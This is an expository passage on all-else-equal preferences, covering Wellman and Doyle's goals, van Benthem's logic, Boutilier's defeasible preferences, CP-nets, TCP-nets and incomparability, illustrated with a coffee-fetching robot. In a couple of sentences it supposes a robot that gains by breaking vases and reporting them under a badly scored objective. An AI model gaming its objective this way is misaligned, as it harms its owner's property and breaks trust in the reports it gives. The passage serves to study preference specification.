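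A different choice of attributes makes going without a raincoat the goal. With "raincoat and in the rain" and "no raincoat and in the rain" as the attributes, only the dry outcomes remain comparable. Wellman and Doyle prove a general version of this result. Suppose some framing makes neither a proposition nor its negation a strict goal. Then either the proposition makes no difference to preference in any framing, or one framing makes it a strict goal and another makes its negation a strict goal.

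They also prove a result in the other direction. If a new framing divides the residual at least as finely as the old one, every goal in the old framing remains a goal, because a finer division can only remove comparisons. From this they conclude that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing, which is too strong. Suppose outcomes combine coffee or no coffee with an intact or broken vase, and the owner values the vase more than the coffee. Coffee is a goal in the exact framing with those two attributes. Another framing describes the same four outcomes by "coffee", "coffee and an intact vase" and "no coffee and a broken vase". In this framing, only coffee with a broken vase and no coffee with an intact vase agree on the last two attributes. The owner prefers to keep the vase, so going without coffee becomes a strict goal, and a robot built on this framing would have a goal opposed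 to its owner's.

Attributes like these look contrived, but the definition of a framing does not exclude them, so the designer has to choose attributes by judging what people care about. Wellman and Doyle suggest three repairs for a preference that reverses, like the one for raincoats. The designer can build the condition into the goal, as in "either I am not in the rain or I am wearing a raincoat". She can look for a more basic attribute, such as being dry, which explains why raincoats are good in the rain. Or she can state the goal only for outcomes in which it rains, the approach developed in conditional preference networks.

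### Equivalence classes instead of attributes

In 1994, Doyle and Wellman generalized the definition so that it no longer needs attributes. For each set of propositions under comparison, the designer specifies which outcomes count as the same in other respects. This sorts the outcomes into equivalence classes, groups whose members all count as the same as one another. Then p is at least as good as q if A ≽ B whenever three conditions hold:

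- A is an outcome with p and without q.
- B is an outcome with q and without p.
- A and B belong to the same equivalence class.

An all-else-equal preference compares only outcomes in the same class. One way to form the classes is to group outcomes that have the same values for all other attributes, but a designer may divide outcomes in any other way and may use different divisions for different comparisons.

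Some of the older logicians' postulates follow from the definition. If coffee is at least as good as tea, then not having tea is at least as good as not having coffee, because both statements compare coffee-without-tea with tea-without-coffee. Transitivity does not follow, even though Doyle and Wellman assume a transitive ranking of individual outcomes, because the definition can be satisfied when there is nothing to compare. If no class contains both a p-without-q outcome and a q-without-p outcome, the definition makes each of p and q at least as good as the other, and so counts them as equally good, because no comparison contradicts either claim.

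Missing outcomes cause a related problem. Doyle and Wellman describe five individuals by height and weight: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Suppose that taller is better and thinner is better, all else being equal. One would expect short and fat to come last, but the two preferences do not rank it against the others, because it differs from each of them in both height and weight. Adding a fictitious individual who is short and trim makes it possible to compare them by changing one attribute at a time. In the errand example, Grind is likewise better than Rush by way of an outcome that is not one of the robot's options, in which the vase is intact, the four euros are gone and the neighbours are awake.

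### A logic with an explicit list

Van Benthem and colleagues put the things held equal into the logical language itself, as a set of formulas Γ (the Greek capital gamma). Two outcomes are equal with respect to Γ if they make exactly the same formulas in Γ true. The central statement, written ⟨Γ⟩≤φ, has this truth condition:

⟨Γ⟩≤φ is true at an outcome w if and only if φ is true at some outcome v such that v ≽ w and v is equal to w with respect to Γ.

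Suppose the robot has no coffee yet and the vase is intact. If Γ contains only "the vase is intact", then ⟨Γ⟩≤coffee means that some outcome with coffee is at least as good as the present one and leaves the vase intact. If Γ is empty, nothing has to stay the same. A second operator requires the outcome with coffee to be strictly better than the present one. A third drops the ranking and requires only that the outcome with coffee match the present one on every statement in Γ.

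Some of the axioms describe the ranking itself. For example, a strictly better outcome is also at least as good. Those that concern "all else being equal" amount to the following:

- Whatever is in Γ stays the same. If Γ contains "the vase is intact" and some outcome equal to the present one has an intact vase, then the vase is intact now.
- Shortening the list keeps every improvement. An outcome that is better with both vase and money equal still qualifies if only the vase has to be equal.
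- Lengthening the list keeps an improvement if the new item has the same truth value before and after. A better outcome with coffee remains available when quiet joins Γ, provided the neighbours are asleep in both outcomes or awake in both.

These rules also cover ideas in game theory such as Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The word "alone" is an all-else-equal clause. If Γ contains the other players' strategies, an outcome is an equilibrium when no player strictly prefers another outcome that is equal with respect to Γ. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) isolates the part of the logic that concerns only equality, with Γ restricted to finite sets of basic propositions.

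For finite Γ, van Benthem and colleagues prove that the axioms are complete, so every statement that is true in all models can be derived from them. A finite Γ is convenient but adds no expressive power, because n formulas have at most 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, and a long enough sentence in ordinary preference logic can cover each one. An infinite Γ would require an infinitely long sentence. The completeness proof also fails when Γ is infinite, because it adds the formulas of Γ to the list one at a time and never finishes. *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning* (Seligman and Girard, 2011) axiomatizes part of the general logic, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full axiomatization for arbitrary infinite sets is still an open problem. A robot with a fixed list of attributes needs only the finite case, but the infinite case is closer to what people mean by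 "all else", since nobody can list everything that should stay the same.

The logic can also be used to test von Wright's principles. Distribution and amplification hold. Asymmetry holds as long as there are outcomes to compare. Transitivity holds if Γ stays the same throughout and some outcomes link the comparisons, but it can fail if Γ changes with the propositions mentioned. Γ does change on von Wright's approach, which holds r fixed when comparing p with q, p fixed when comparing q with r, and q fixed when comparing p with r, so the three preferences concern different pairs of outcomes. Expansion holds in only one direction because van Benthem and colleagues compare all p-outcomes with all q-outcomes, including those where both p and q are true.

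Their translation of "p is better than q" assumes a complete ranking of outcomes. It states that, with everything else equal, no q-outcome is at least as good as any p-outcome. In a complete ranking, that makes every p-outcome better. If the ranking has gaps, the formula can also be true because the outcomes are incomparable, so "p is better than q" and "q is better than p" can both count as true when there is no preference either way. *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LogiKEy* (2020) encodes the logic in a proof assistant, software that checks proofs and searches for counterexamples. The software finds counterexamples to some of these translations when rankings may have gaps, and proves the same translations for complete rankings. Wellman and Doyle also assume a complete ranking behind the goals. Both accounts therefore explain how a partial description leaves outcomes unranked,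 but they need amending for a person whose considered preferences have gaps.

### All else equal or all else normal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who prefers red wine to white, all else being equal, but not if the red is poisoned and the white isn't. On the equality reading used so far, poison is part of the residual, so the preference applies when both glasses are safe or both are poisoned. It does not rank a poisoned red against a safe white.

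People also use the phrase to mean "all else being normal". On this normality reading, the man's preference covers ordinary, unpoisoned wine, and exceptions don't count against it. Neither reading implies that he should choose the poisoned glass, but they give different results in other cases. Van Benthem and colleagues consider someone who prefers red wine except with fish. The preference holds on the normality reading, with fish as an exception. It fails on the equality reading because white is better when both meals are fish. For a finite list of conditions, they treat the equality reading roughly as a set of normality readings, one for each combination of circumstances.

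*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) develops a logic of the second kind, in which a more specific preference can override a general one. Its basic statement, I(B | A), means "ideally B, given A", and is true if B holds in all the best of the outcomes where A holds. A person can consistently say that she wants coffee, that she wants tea instead if the coffee will be delayed, and that late at night she wants coffee even if it will be delayed. On the equality reading, the second statement would contradict the first.

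Boutilier ranks outcomes twice, once by preference and once by how normal they are. Suppose an agent prefers dry weather and would rather not carry an umbrella, but wants one if it rains. The morning is cloudy, and cloudy days are usually rainy. The best outcome is a dry day without an umbrella, but the agent should plan for rain, the normal outcome on a cloudy day, and take the umbrella.

Boutilier objects that Doyle and Wellman's condition is very strong and probably seldom applies, since it requires a preference to hold in every circumstance. Doyle and Wellman had compared the two approaches earlier that year and thought that Boutilier's captured the default status of preferences more directly, while theirs could express patterns that hold in all contexts and not just the most likely ones. The difference matters if, for example, the robot has already broken the vase. "Coffee is better,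 all else being equal" still ranks coffee with a broken vase above no coffee with a broken vase. I(coffee) concerns only the best outcomes, in which the vase may well be intact, so it gives the robot no guidance.

For guidance in such cases, Boutilier borrows System Z, a method from research on default reasoning that treats every outcome as being as good as the stated preferences allow. Boutilier acknowledges that, given separate preferences for A and for B, the method may no longer favour A once B has failed, although modified versions address this problem.

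The method also makes the agent indifferent to anything nobody has mentioned. Boutilier defends this with the example of a robot that must move some equipment to paint a blemished part. If nobody has said where the equipment should go, any location should be acceptable. But the same assumption applies to things the user cares about and forgot to mention. If the owner mentions only coffee, every outcome with coffee is equally acceptable, whether the vase is intact or broken, as under the cup count. The equality reading, by contrast, doesn't rank those outcomes against each other.

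## Conditional preference networks

Some preferences reverse with circumstances, like the dog owner's preference for a raincoat when it rains. One of Wellman and Doyle's remedies was to state such a preference only for the circumstances where it holds. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, applies this remedy to every attribute of an outcome. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and three colleagues introduced CP-nets in 1999, and *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) explains fully how they work.

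A CP-net is a graph with a table for each attribute. An arrow runs from a parent attribute to a child attribute if a person's preference about the child's value depends on the parent's value. Each attribute's table has a row for every combination of its parents' values, and each row ranks the attribute's own values, all else being equal.

### Eight dinners

Suppose the owner asks her robot to plan a dinner with a main course, a wine and a dessert. Her preferences fit into three small tables, shown here together.

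| Attribute | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | fish over meat |
| Wine | main course | with fish, white over red; with meat, red over white |
| Dessert | none | cake over fruit |

An improving flip changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher and leaves everything else alone. One dinner is better than another if a chain of improving flips leads up to it from the other. Leaving dessert aside, the worst dinner is meat with white wine, and three flips lead from there to the best:

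1. Change the white wine to red, because red is better with meat.
2. Change the meat to fish, because fish is better whatever the wine.
3. Change the red wine back to white, because white is better with fish.

The order is therefore fish with white, fish with red, meat with red, meat with white. The tables rank all six pairs of these four combinations.

Adding a choice of cake or fruit gives eight dinners and 28 pairs:

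- In 12 pairs, the dinners have the same dessert, and the chain ranks them.
- In 4 pairs, they differ only in dessert, and the dinner with cake is better.
- In 6 pairs, the dinner with the better main course and wine also has the cake, so it is better.
- In the remaining 6 pairs, the dinner with the better main course and wine has the fruit, and the tables do not rank them.

The tables rank 22 pairs and leave 6 unranked. For example, they do not put fish with white wine and fruit above meat with white wine and cake, because no row gives the trade-off between main course and dessert.

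Fourteen full rankings of the eight dinners agree with every row. Boutilier and colleagues define a network's implied preferences as those shared by all such rankings. They prove that in an acyclic network, one whose arrows never lead back to where they started, the implied preferences are exactly those that chains of improving flips establish.

A conditional preference network can be much shorter than a full ranking of outcomes. Twenty yes-or-no attributes describe over a million outcomes, but if no attribute has more than two parents, the network needs at most 80 rows. Each extra parent doubles the length of an attribute's table, so the network stays short only if each preference depends on few other attributes.

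### The hidden priority of parents

The owner's tables imply that the main course matters more to her than the wine, though she never said so. Fish with red wine goes against her preference about wine, while meat with red wine goes against her preference about the main course. Fish with red is still better, because she prefers fish to meat whatever the wine. Boutilier and colleagues call this result somewhat surprising. It follows from the all-else-equal reading, under which a preference about a parent variable must hold even when the child variable has a less preferred value.

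An arrow therefore records more than a dependence. If the owner thinks red wine spoils fish so badly that she would rather have meat with it, these tables misrepresent her, and the network needs an arrow from the wine to the main course.

This priority does not decide every comparison. Suppose the owner replaces dessert with a cheese course, and prefers goat's cheese with white wine and cheddar with red. Meat with red wine and cheddar violates one preference, the one about the main course. Fish with red wine and goat's cheese violates two, those about the wine and the cheese. The tables do not rank these two dinners because they do not specify whether two violations further down the network outweigh one at the top. They rank the other 27 pairs, and only two full rankings of the dinners are consistent with them. The cheese course leaves fewer pairs unranked than dessert did because the preference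 about cheese depends on the wine, whereas the preference about dessert depends on no other course.

### Finding the best outcome

The robot can find the best dinner in one pass through the attributes. It takes parents before children and gives each attribute its best value given the choices already made, so it chooses fish, then white wine, then cake. The method also works when some values are fixed in advance. If the fishmonger is closed, the robot starts with meat and adds red wine and cake. If a guest has brought red wine, the robot serves it with fish and cake.

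This works because applying the procedure to any other dinner with the same fixed values leads to the same final dinner, and each change along the way is an improving flip. The final dinner is therefore better than all the others with those fixed values. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

Boutilier and colleagues describe a program that uses this method to display medical records. A doctor states preferences about how to show six items, including scans, a graph and written notes. At first, the program hides a CT image and shows an X-ray with its regions marked, which the doctor prefers when the CT image is hidden. If a reader zooms in on part of the CT image, the program keeps that choice fixed and runs through the network again. It then shows the X-ray without the markings and adds a summary of the notes.

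An acyclic network with complete tables has exactly one best outcome, however many pairs it leaves unranked. The unranked pairs matter when that outcome is unavailable. For example, the coffee errand is a CP-net with four attributes and no arrows. Its best outcome is coffee with the vase intact, no money spent and the neighbours asleep. None of the robot's three options achieves this.

The same thing happens at dinner if the budget covers fish or cake but not both. Two affordable dinners are then undominated: fish with white wine and fruit, and meat with red wine and cake. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, describe a search method that tries better values first and discards combinations that break a constraint. The first outcome it finds is always undominated, and it finds this outcome without comparing outcomes with each other.

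The order in which the program considers the attributes determines which undominated outcome it finds first. If the robot starts with the main course, it finds the fish dinner. If it starts with dessert, it chooses cake, can no longer afford fish and ends up with meat. The network allows either order because no arrow connects the main course and dessert, so a programmer's arbitrary choice of order can decide between two dinners that the owner never compared.

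### Comparing two outcomes

Deciding whether one given outcome beats another is usually much harder than finding the best outcome. The robot has to search for a chain of improving flips, and a flip that looks promising can lead to a dead end. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a man choosing evening clothes prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. He wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't.

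Suppose a program has to decide whether a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is better than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt. It starts from the second outfit and tries to reach the first by changing one garment at a time, where each change must be an improvement. If it changes the trousers to black, it cannot reach the first outfit, because black trousers are always better and it can never change them back. If it changes the jacket to black instead, the suit no longer matches, so a white shirt becomes better than a red one. Changing the shirt to white then produces the first outfit, which shows that the first outfit is better.

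Some chains are also very long. With yes-or-no attributes, an attribute with no children never needs to change more than once. A parent may have to switch back and forth so that its children can change, but it needs at most one more change than all its children combined. If there is never more than one directed path between two attributes, no attribute in a network of n attributes needs more than n changes, so a chain of at most n² flips is enough. This limit no longer applies when many paths connect the same attributes, and in some acyclic networks the shortest chain grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

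The difficulty of a comparison therefore depends on the shape of the network. The table gives the worst case for yes-or-no attributes.

| Shape of the network | Difficulty of deciding whether one outcome beats another |
|---|---|
| Tree, in which each attribute has at most one parent | time proportional to n² |
| No loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored, and a limited number of parents | polynomial time |
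| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic network | at least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| Any network, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

When the network is a tree, a program can work upwards from the attributes without children and never has to undo a flip. In the NP-complete case, a chain of flips is short enough to check quickly once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every such network. Boutilier and colleagues did not settle exactly how hard the problem is for acyclic networks.

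*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that comparing outcomes in cyclic networks is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Comparing outcomes belongs to this class because a program can follow even an exponentially long chain of improving flips while storing little more than the current outcome. To show that the comparison is as hard as any problem in the class, the paper translates planning problems into CP-nets. An action that changes one fact about the world becomes a row in a table, and a plan becomes a chain of improving flips. The result holds even for networks whose preferences are known to be consistent.

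According to Yaman and desJardins (2012), in *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, the fast method for trees can miss chains that exist when attributes have more than two values. They identify a class of networks that avoids this problem. In these networks, the values of each attribute run in one direction, such as from early to late, and the preferences of its children change at a single point on that scale. In one example, a person always prefers earlier meetings, and prefers the conference room for morning meetings and the office for afternoon ones. A search for a chain then needs to consider only two values of each attribute, so comparisons are no harder than with yes-or-no attributes. Yaman and desJardins intended this format as a first step towards learning CP-nets from observed choices.

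Many applications need only a weaker comparison. A shop listing products for a customer, for example, only has to avoid placing a product below a worse one. Boutilier and colleagues give a quick test for acyclic networks. The test looks for an attribute on which two outcomes differ although they agree on all of its ancestors in the network. The outcome with the better value of that attribute cannot be the worse one overall, so it may go first. The test allows at least one order for any pair, and a program can use it to sort a whole list without contradicting the network.

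The test sometimes proves that two outcomes are unranked. If one dinner has fish and fruit and another has meat and cake, the fish dinner can go first because of its main course and the meat dinner can go first because of its dessert, so neither is better. A sorted list still puts one of them first, so anyone who reads it as a ranking will see a preference that the owner does not have.

### Cyclic and contradictory tables

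An acyclic network is always consistent, meaning at least one full ranking agrees with all its tables. One such ranking for the dinners puts every fish dinner above every meat dinner, then sorts each group by wine, then by dessert. Sorting by parents before children produces such a ranking for any acyclic network.

Cyclic networks have no such guarantee. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. The main course and the wine are each other's parents. These preferences are consistent. Meat with red and fish with white are both undominated, and each is better than either mismatched dinner. No acyclic network can express these preferences, because an acyclic network would have to rank one matching dinner above the other.

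Now suppose the diner wants the wine to match the food but wants the food to contrast with the wine. He prefers white wine with fish and red with meat, but he prefers meat if the wine is white and fish if it is red. Starting from fish with white wine, he can switch to meat, then to red wine, then to fish, and then back to white. He prefers each new dinner to the last, yet he ends where he started, so his tables imply that every dinner is better than itself. Each row looks sensible on its own, and the contradiction appears only when the rows are combined. Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking a network for such contradictions is also PSPACE-complete.

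Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Boutilier and colleagues found it difficult to think of natural cyclic networks, since attributes in a cycle must all be equally important. They suggest merging such attributes into one, so the diner could have a single attribute, "main course and wine", with four values. But merging makes the tables longer and comparisons slower. Goldsmith and colleagues reply that acyclic networks cannot capture people's preferences even in some simple cases, such as when the diner likes both matching dinners equally or cannot compare them. A designer who chooses acyclic networks, which are always consistent, therefore gives up the ability to represent some of what people want.

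Adding indifference to an acyclic network can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the owner is indifferent between fish and meat, all else being equal, but still wants white wine with fish and red with meat. Fish with white is then better than fish with red, which is as good as meat with red. Meat with red is better than meat with white, which is as good as fish with white, so fish with white would have to be better than itself. Leaving the row for the main course empty avoids the problem, because the tables then contain no comparison between fish and meat.

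### Adding relative importance

CP-nets leave most pairs unranked when there are many attributes and few arrows. Four independent yes-or-no attributes, like the owner's four goals for the coffee errand, leave almost half of the pairs unranked. With ten such attributes, the tables rank only 58,025 of 523,776 pairs, or 11%. A robot with many independent preferences may therefore have few dominated options.

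Brafman and colleagues reduce the gaps by letting people state which attributes matter more. They call the extended format a TCP-net (T for trade-offs). If the main course matters more than dessert, then a dinner with a better main course is better whatever the dessert, as long as everything else is equal. A chain can now also include a step that improves the more important attribute even if it worsens the less important one.

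This statement ranks four of the six pairs of dinners that the original tables left unranked. In each of the other two pairs, the dinners have the same main course, but one has the better wine and the other has the better dessert. If the owner adds that wine is more important than dessert, all 28 pairs are ranked.

Importance can depend on circumstances too. In one of Brafman and colleagues' examples, a smoker is flying from Israel to a conference in the United States. On a daytime KLM flight, he cares more about a stopover in Amsterdam than about a business-class seat. On a daytime British Airways flight, he cares more about the seat, because it is hard to find a good place to smoke at Heathrow.

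Under these statements, even the smallest improvement in the more important attribute outweighs any loss in the less important one. That may be acceptable when each attribute has two values, but Brafman and colleagues concede that it can be too strong when there are more. For example, a traveller may accept a slightly worse airline for a better departure time, but not the worst airline of all. Brafman and colleagues suggest merging the two attributes in such cases and listing the preferred combinations, which again makes the table longer.

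The strictness matters if the owner gets the priorities wrong. If she tells the robot that coffee is more important than the vase, two cups and a broken vase become better than one cup and an intact vase. The original all-else-equal preferences left these outcomes unranked. The importance statement brings back the trade that made the cup count dangerous, and no amount of damage to the vase can outweigh an extra cup.

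TCP-nets also make consistency harder to check. Brafman and colleagues prove that a network is consistent if its arrows, including those that show importance, form no cycle under any of the conditions on which importance depends. Checking this is coNP-hard even if each importance statement depends on only one attribute, so no known method is fast in every case. The check is easy when there are few potential cycles and each statement depends on at most two yes-or-no attributes. Finding the best outcome is still as simple as before, because importance does not matter when the robot is free to give each attribute its best value.

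Conditional preference theories, developed by the computer scientist Nic Wilson, also let a statement list attributes that may vary freely. In a CP-net, "an intact vase is better than a broken one" compares only errands that are otherwise the same. In Wilson's language, the owner can say that an intact vase is better whatever happens to the coffee, the money and the neighbours' sleep. An errand that brings no coffee, costs four euros and wakes the neighbours is then better than one that breaks the vase but is otherwise perfect. A TCP-net in which the vase is more important than each of the other attributes does not rank these two errands, because each step that repairs the vase can worsen only one other attribute.

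Wilson's *Consistency and Constrained Optimisation for Conditional Preferences* (2004) shows that the language can express everything in a TCP-net as well as much stronger statements of importance. His *Extending CP-nets with stronger conditional preference statements* gives simple conditions that ensure consistency and still let a program find best outcomes efficiently. Goldsmith and colleagues' hardness results apply to both extensions, so neither makes it easier in general to compare two outcomes. Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010) connect this work with the older logic of preference by constructing a logic that contains CP-nets and their extensions as special cases.

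Letting other attributes vary moves a preference away from "all else being equal" and towards a rule that takes priority over other preferences. Such a rule can stop a robot from sacrificing the vase to bring more coffee, but it also permits the robot to give up everything else to save the vase. The owner has to decide whether she means that, a decision she doesn't have to make when using a CP-net without importance statements.

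### Duties that apply after a violation

Researchers have also used CP-nets to represent moral and legal rules. Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, treat an obligation as a society's preference for situations in which people comply over otherwise identical situations in which they don't. They focus on contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once someone has broken another rule. For example, a company that delivers goods late may have to pay compensation.

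The main example is a seaside town whose residents dislike both dogs and fences. The town forbids dogs and forbids fences around houses without dogs, but anyone who keeps a dog must put up a fence. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, cannot express this duty to fence in a dog. It counts something as obligatory only if it is true in every ideal world, and an ideal version of the town has no dogs and so no fences.

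A CP-net can, with "dog" as the parent of "fence". The tables state that no dog is better than a dog, that a fence is better if there is a dog, and that no fence is better if there isn't. The four possible situations form a chain like the one for main course and wine:

1. no dog and no fence
2. a fence but no dog
3. a dog and a fence
4. a dog and no fence

A resident who has a dog does better to put up a fence, but the fence never makes up for having the dog. The implicit priority of parent variables over their children is useful here because it ranks the original duty, not to have a dog, above the duty to put up a fence once that duty is violated.

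A robot's designer could use the same structure to handle mistakes, specifying that a vase should stay intact and that the robot should report any breakage. Under a scalar objective that awards more points for a report than it deducts for a breakage, the robot would gain by breaking vases and reporting them. The CP-net rules out this particular error because it ranks an intact vase above a broken one whether or not the robot reports. Once the vase has broken, the CP-net still ranks reporting above not reporting, whereas Boutilier's earlier logic of ideal outcomes could give no guidance in that case.

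But a duty in a CP-net is only an all-else-equal preference, so it doesn't forbid the robot from breaking the vase to get more coffee. A designer who wants the duty to override other aims needs a statement of importance or a separate constraint. Calegari and colleagues' formal language also covers only rules that require or permit a single condition, so it can't express, for instance, a duty to do one of two things. They describe their work as preliminary.

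Their model distinguishes two ways something can be permitted. The town's rules explicitly allow residents to keep a cat or not, and the network represents this as indifference between the two. The rules do not mention bobcats, so the network has no table for them, and situations with and without a bobcat are incomparable. John, a resident, concludes that he may keep his bobcat because no rule forbids it. Mary, the mayor, thinks he should have asked first. The network shows that the rules leave the question open, but whether John may keep the bobcat until it is settled depends on how people treat cases the rules don't cover.

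## Incomparability, indifference and unstated preference

The seaside town's rules do not rank a house with a bobcat against one without, because nobody had thought about bobcats. The owner of the coffee robot has thought about Grind and Buy and still can't rank them. She likes the blue mug and the green mug equally, so she doesn't mind which one the robot uses. A robot that can't tell these cases apart may treat something she never considered, or cannot settle, as something that makes no difference to her.

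### The small-improvement test

Philosophers distinguish indifference from incomparability by making one of the options slightly better. Suppose the owner's daughter, Clara, is choosing between a career in law and a career as a cellist, and prefers neither. The law firm then raises its offer by €500 a year. Write A for the original law career, A+ for the better-paid one and B for music. If Clara had found law and music equally good, she would now have to choose law:

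1. If A and B are equally good, A ≽ B and B ≽ A.
2. Clara prefers the raise, so A+ ≻ A. Since A ≽ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B.
3. If B ≽ A+ were also true, then A ≽ B and B ≽ A+ would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A.
4. Therefore A+ ≻ B.

Clara, however, is still as torn as before. Law and music are therefore not equally good to her, and since she prefers neither, they are incomparable. The mugs, by contrast, are equally good to their owner, since she takes the blue one if the robot adds a biscuit to it. But she still can't rank Buy against Grind if the café takes ten cents off the price of coffee.

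If a raise did tip Clara towards law, that wouldn't prove the careers had been equally good, because a large enough improvement can also end an incomparability. The test also depends on transitivity, so it can mislead in cases like the row of 1,000 cups of coffee. Suppose a drinker can't taste a difference of fewer than 50 grains of sugar. The drinker is indifferent between cups with 60 and 30 grains and prefers a cup with 5 grains to the one with 60, but can't tell 5 grains from 30. These answers follow the same pattern as Clara's, although the drinker has no conflict of values. Dull senses don't explain Clara's answers, because she can read the €500 in her contract.

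### Vagueness, ignorance and parity

Philosophers disagree about why people like Clara fail the test. John Broome attributes it to vagueness. Suppose the law firm's offer rises from €10,000 to €1 million a year in steps of €500. Clara prefers music at the bottom of the scale and law at the top. If the careers were strictly incomparable in between, there would be one exact salary at which music stopped being better and another at which law started to be, and it is hard to believe that either exists. On Broome's view, "law is better for Clara" is neither definitely true nor definitely false in the middle of the scale, just as "he is bald" is neither for a man with thinning hair. Ruth Chang objects that people can settle borderline baldness by decree and lose nothing, whereas deciding by decree which career is better seems to leave a real question unanswered.

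Others think that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that Clara doesn't know which. This explains why she keeps deliberating, as if there were an answer to find, and why the raise doesn't help. If the true difference could be worth €20,000 a year in either direction, €500 is unlikely to settle her choice. But uncertainty about how each career would turn out doesn't by itself explain her answers. In standard decision theory, agents rank uncertain prospects too, and €500 would break an exact tie. Clara must also be unsure what she wants or what would be good for her.

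Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equal. She starts with a law career so miserable that music is clearly better, then imagines improving it in small steps until it becomes the career Clara has been offered. Chang holds that a small improvement in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so law and music must still be comparable at the end. Neither is better, and the small-improvement test shows that they are not equal, so they are "on a par". The view's advantage is that it makes sense of Clara's efforts to weigh law against music. Critics reply that many small steps can together produce a change that no single step makes, as in the ancient puzzle where adding one grain never turns a few grains into a heap.

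Options on a par count as incomparable under the usual definitions in terms of ≽, because neither is at least as good as the other. A scalar objective therefore cannot represent parity either.

### Unstated, unknown and absent preferences

When a set of preferences leaves Grind and Buy unranked, the gap can have three sources, and each calls for a different response.

| Gap | The owner's situation | What could fill it |
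|---|---|---|
| Unstated preference | She would pay four euros for quiet but has not told the robot | Asking her |
| Unknown preference | She has a ranking but has not worked out what it is | Reflection, experience or evidence from her choices |
| Absent preference | She has considered the matter fully and ranks neither option above the other | Only a new decision of her own |

Wellman and Doyle assume that a complete ranking lies behind an agent's goals, so they treat every gap as an unstated preference. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie, 2002), a master's thesis that Doyle supervised, makes the same assumption and describes each statement as narrowing down the full rankings that the person might have. There are about 21 trillion ways to rank the 16 possible outcomes without ties, and 1,680,384 of them agree with the owner's four statements about coffee, vase,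 money and quiet. If she has a complete ranking, as Wellman and Doyle assume, and it has no ties, then it is one of these 1,680,384.

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but does not assume that a person can compare any two alternatives. Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, because it describes real people inaccurately and is hard to accept even as an ideal. One of the paper's theorems was false as stated. Aumann (1964) published a correction under the same title, showing among other things that the theorem holds when finitely many linear functions define the preference order.

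### Preferences as agreement among utility functions

A later theorem describes incomplete preferences over lotteries exactly. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published it in 2004, and Shapley and Baucells had reached a similar result in 1998. For a finite set of outcomes, it concerns preferences that satisfy three conditions besides the trivial one that every lottery is at least as good as itself:

- Transitivity.
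- Independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when a gamble between p and some third lottery is at least as good as the same gamble with q in place of p.
- Continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same is true of the lotteries that the two sequences approach.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

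p ≽ q exactly when the expected value of u under p is at least its expected value under q, for every u in U.

If U contains a single function, this is ordinary expected utility. If it contains several, the person prefers one lottery to another only when every function in U gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second, and at least one gives it a higher one.

Suppose two functions represent Clara's preferences. The first puts more weight on security and the second on creative work.

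| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 |
| Law with the raise | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Music | 2 | 9 |
| Teaching | 4 | 5 |
| Coin toss between law and music | 5 | 6 |

The raise increases law's score on both functions, but music still scores higher on the second, so Clara's preferences fit the pattern that the small-improvement test detects. More surprisingly, she prefers the coin toss to teaching, because both functions rank it higher, even though she doesn't prefer either of its possible outcomes to teaching. This could not happen with a single utility function, because the average of the two careers' scores can exceed teaching's score only if at least one of them does.

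The same mathematics fits both unknown and absent preferences, so the theorem can't be used to tell which kind of gap Clara has. If she has a complete ranking that she hasn't discovered, one function in the set, or some mixture of them, may be the true one. If she has no such ranking, only the set as a whole describes her. The theorem is also harder to extend to infinite sets of outcomes. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that, given strong independence, a standard continuity axiom guarantees a set of utilities when the space of options has countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many.

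### Converting statements into one utility function

Many decision programs need a single number for each outcome. Comparing two numbers is quick, but working out from all-else-equal statements whether one outcome is preferred to another can require a long search. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) gives a method for building a utility function that agrees with any consistent set of such statements about yes-or-no attributes.

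The method first turns each statement into patterns of ones, zeros and asterisks, with one position for each attribute. An asterisk means the attribute may take either value but must be the same on both sides. If the positions stand for coffee, intact vase, money saved and quiet, "coffee is better than no coffee" becomes 1∗∗∗ ≻ 0∗∗∗, which covers eight pairs of outcomes. The method then builds a graph with a point for each outcome and, for each pair, an arrow from the better outcome to the worse one. A loop would mean the statements contradict each other. If there is no loop, the method can score the outcomes from their positions in the graph.

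McGeachie and Doyle describe four ways to do this and compare them on seven outcomes. The stated preferences rank outcome 1 above 2, outcome 3 above 4, and outcome 4 above both 5 and 6. None of them involves outcome 7.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest chain of worse outcomes below it | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
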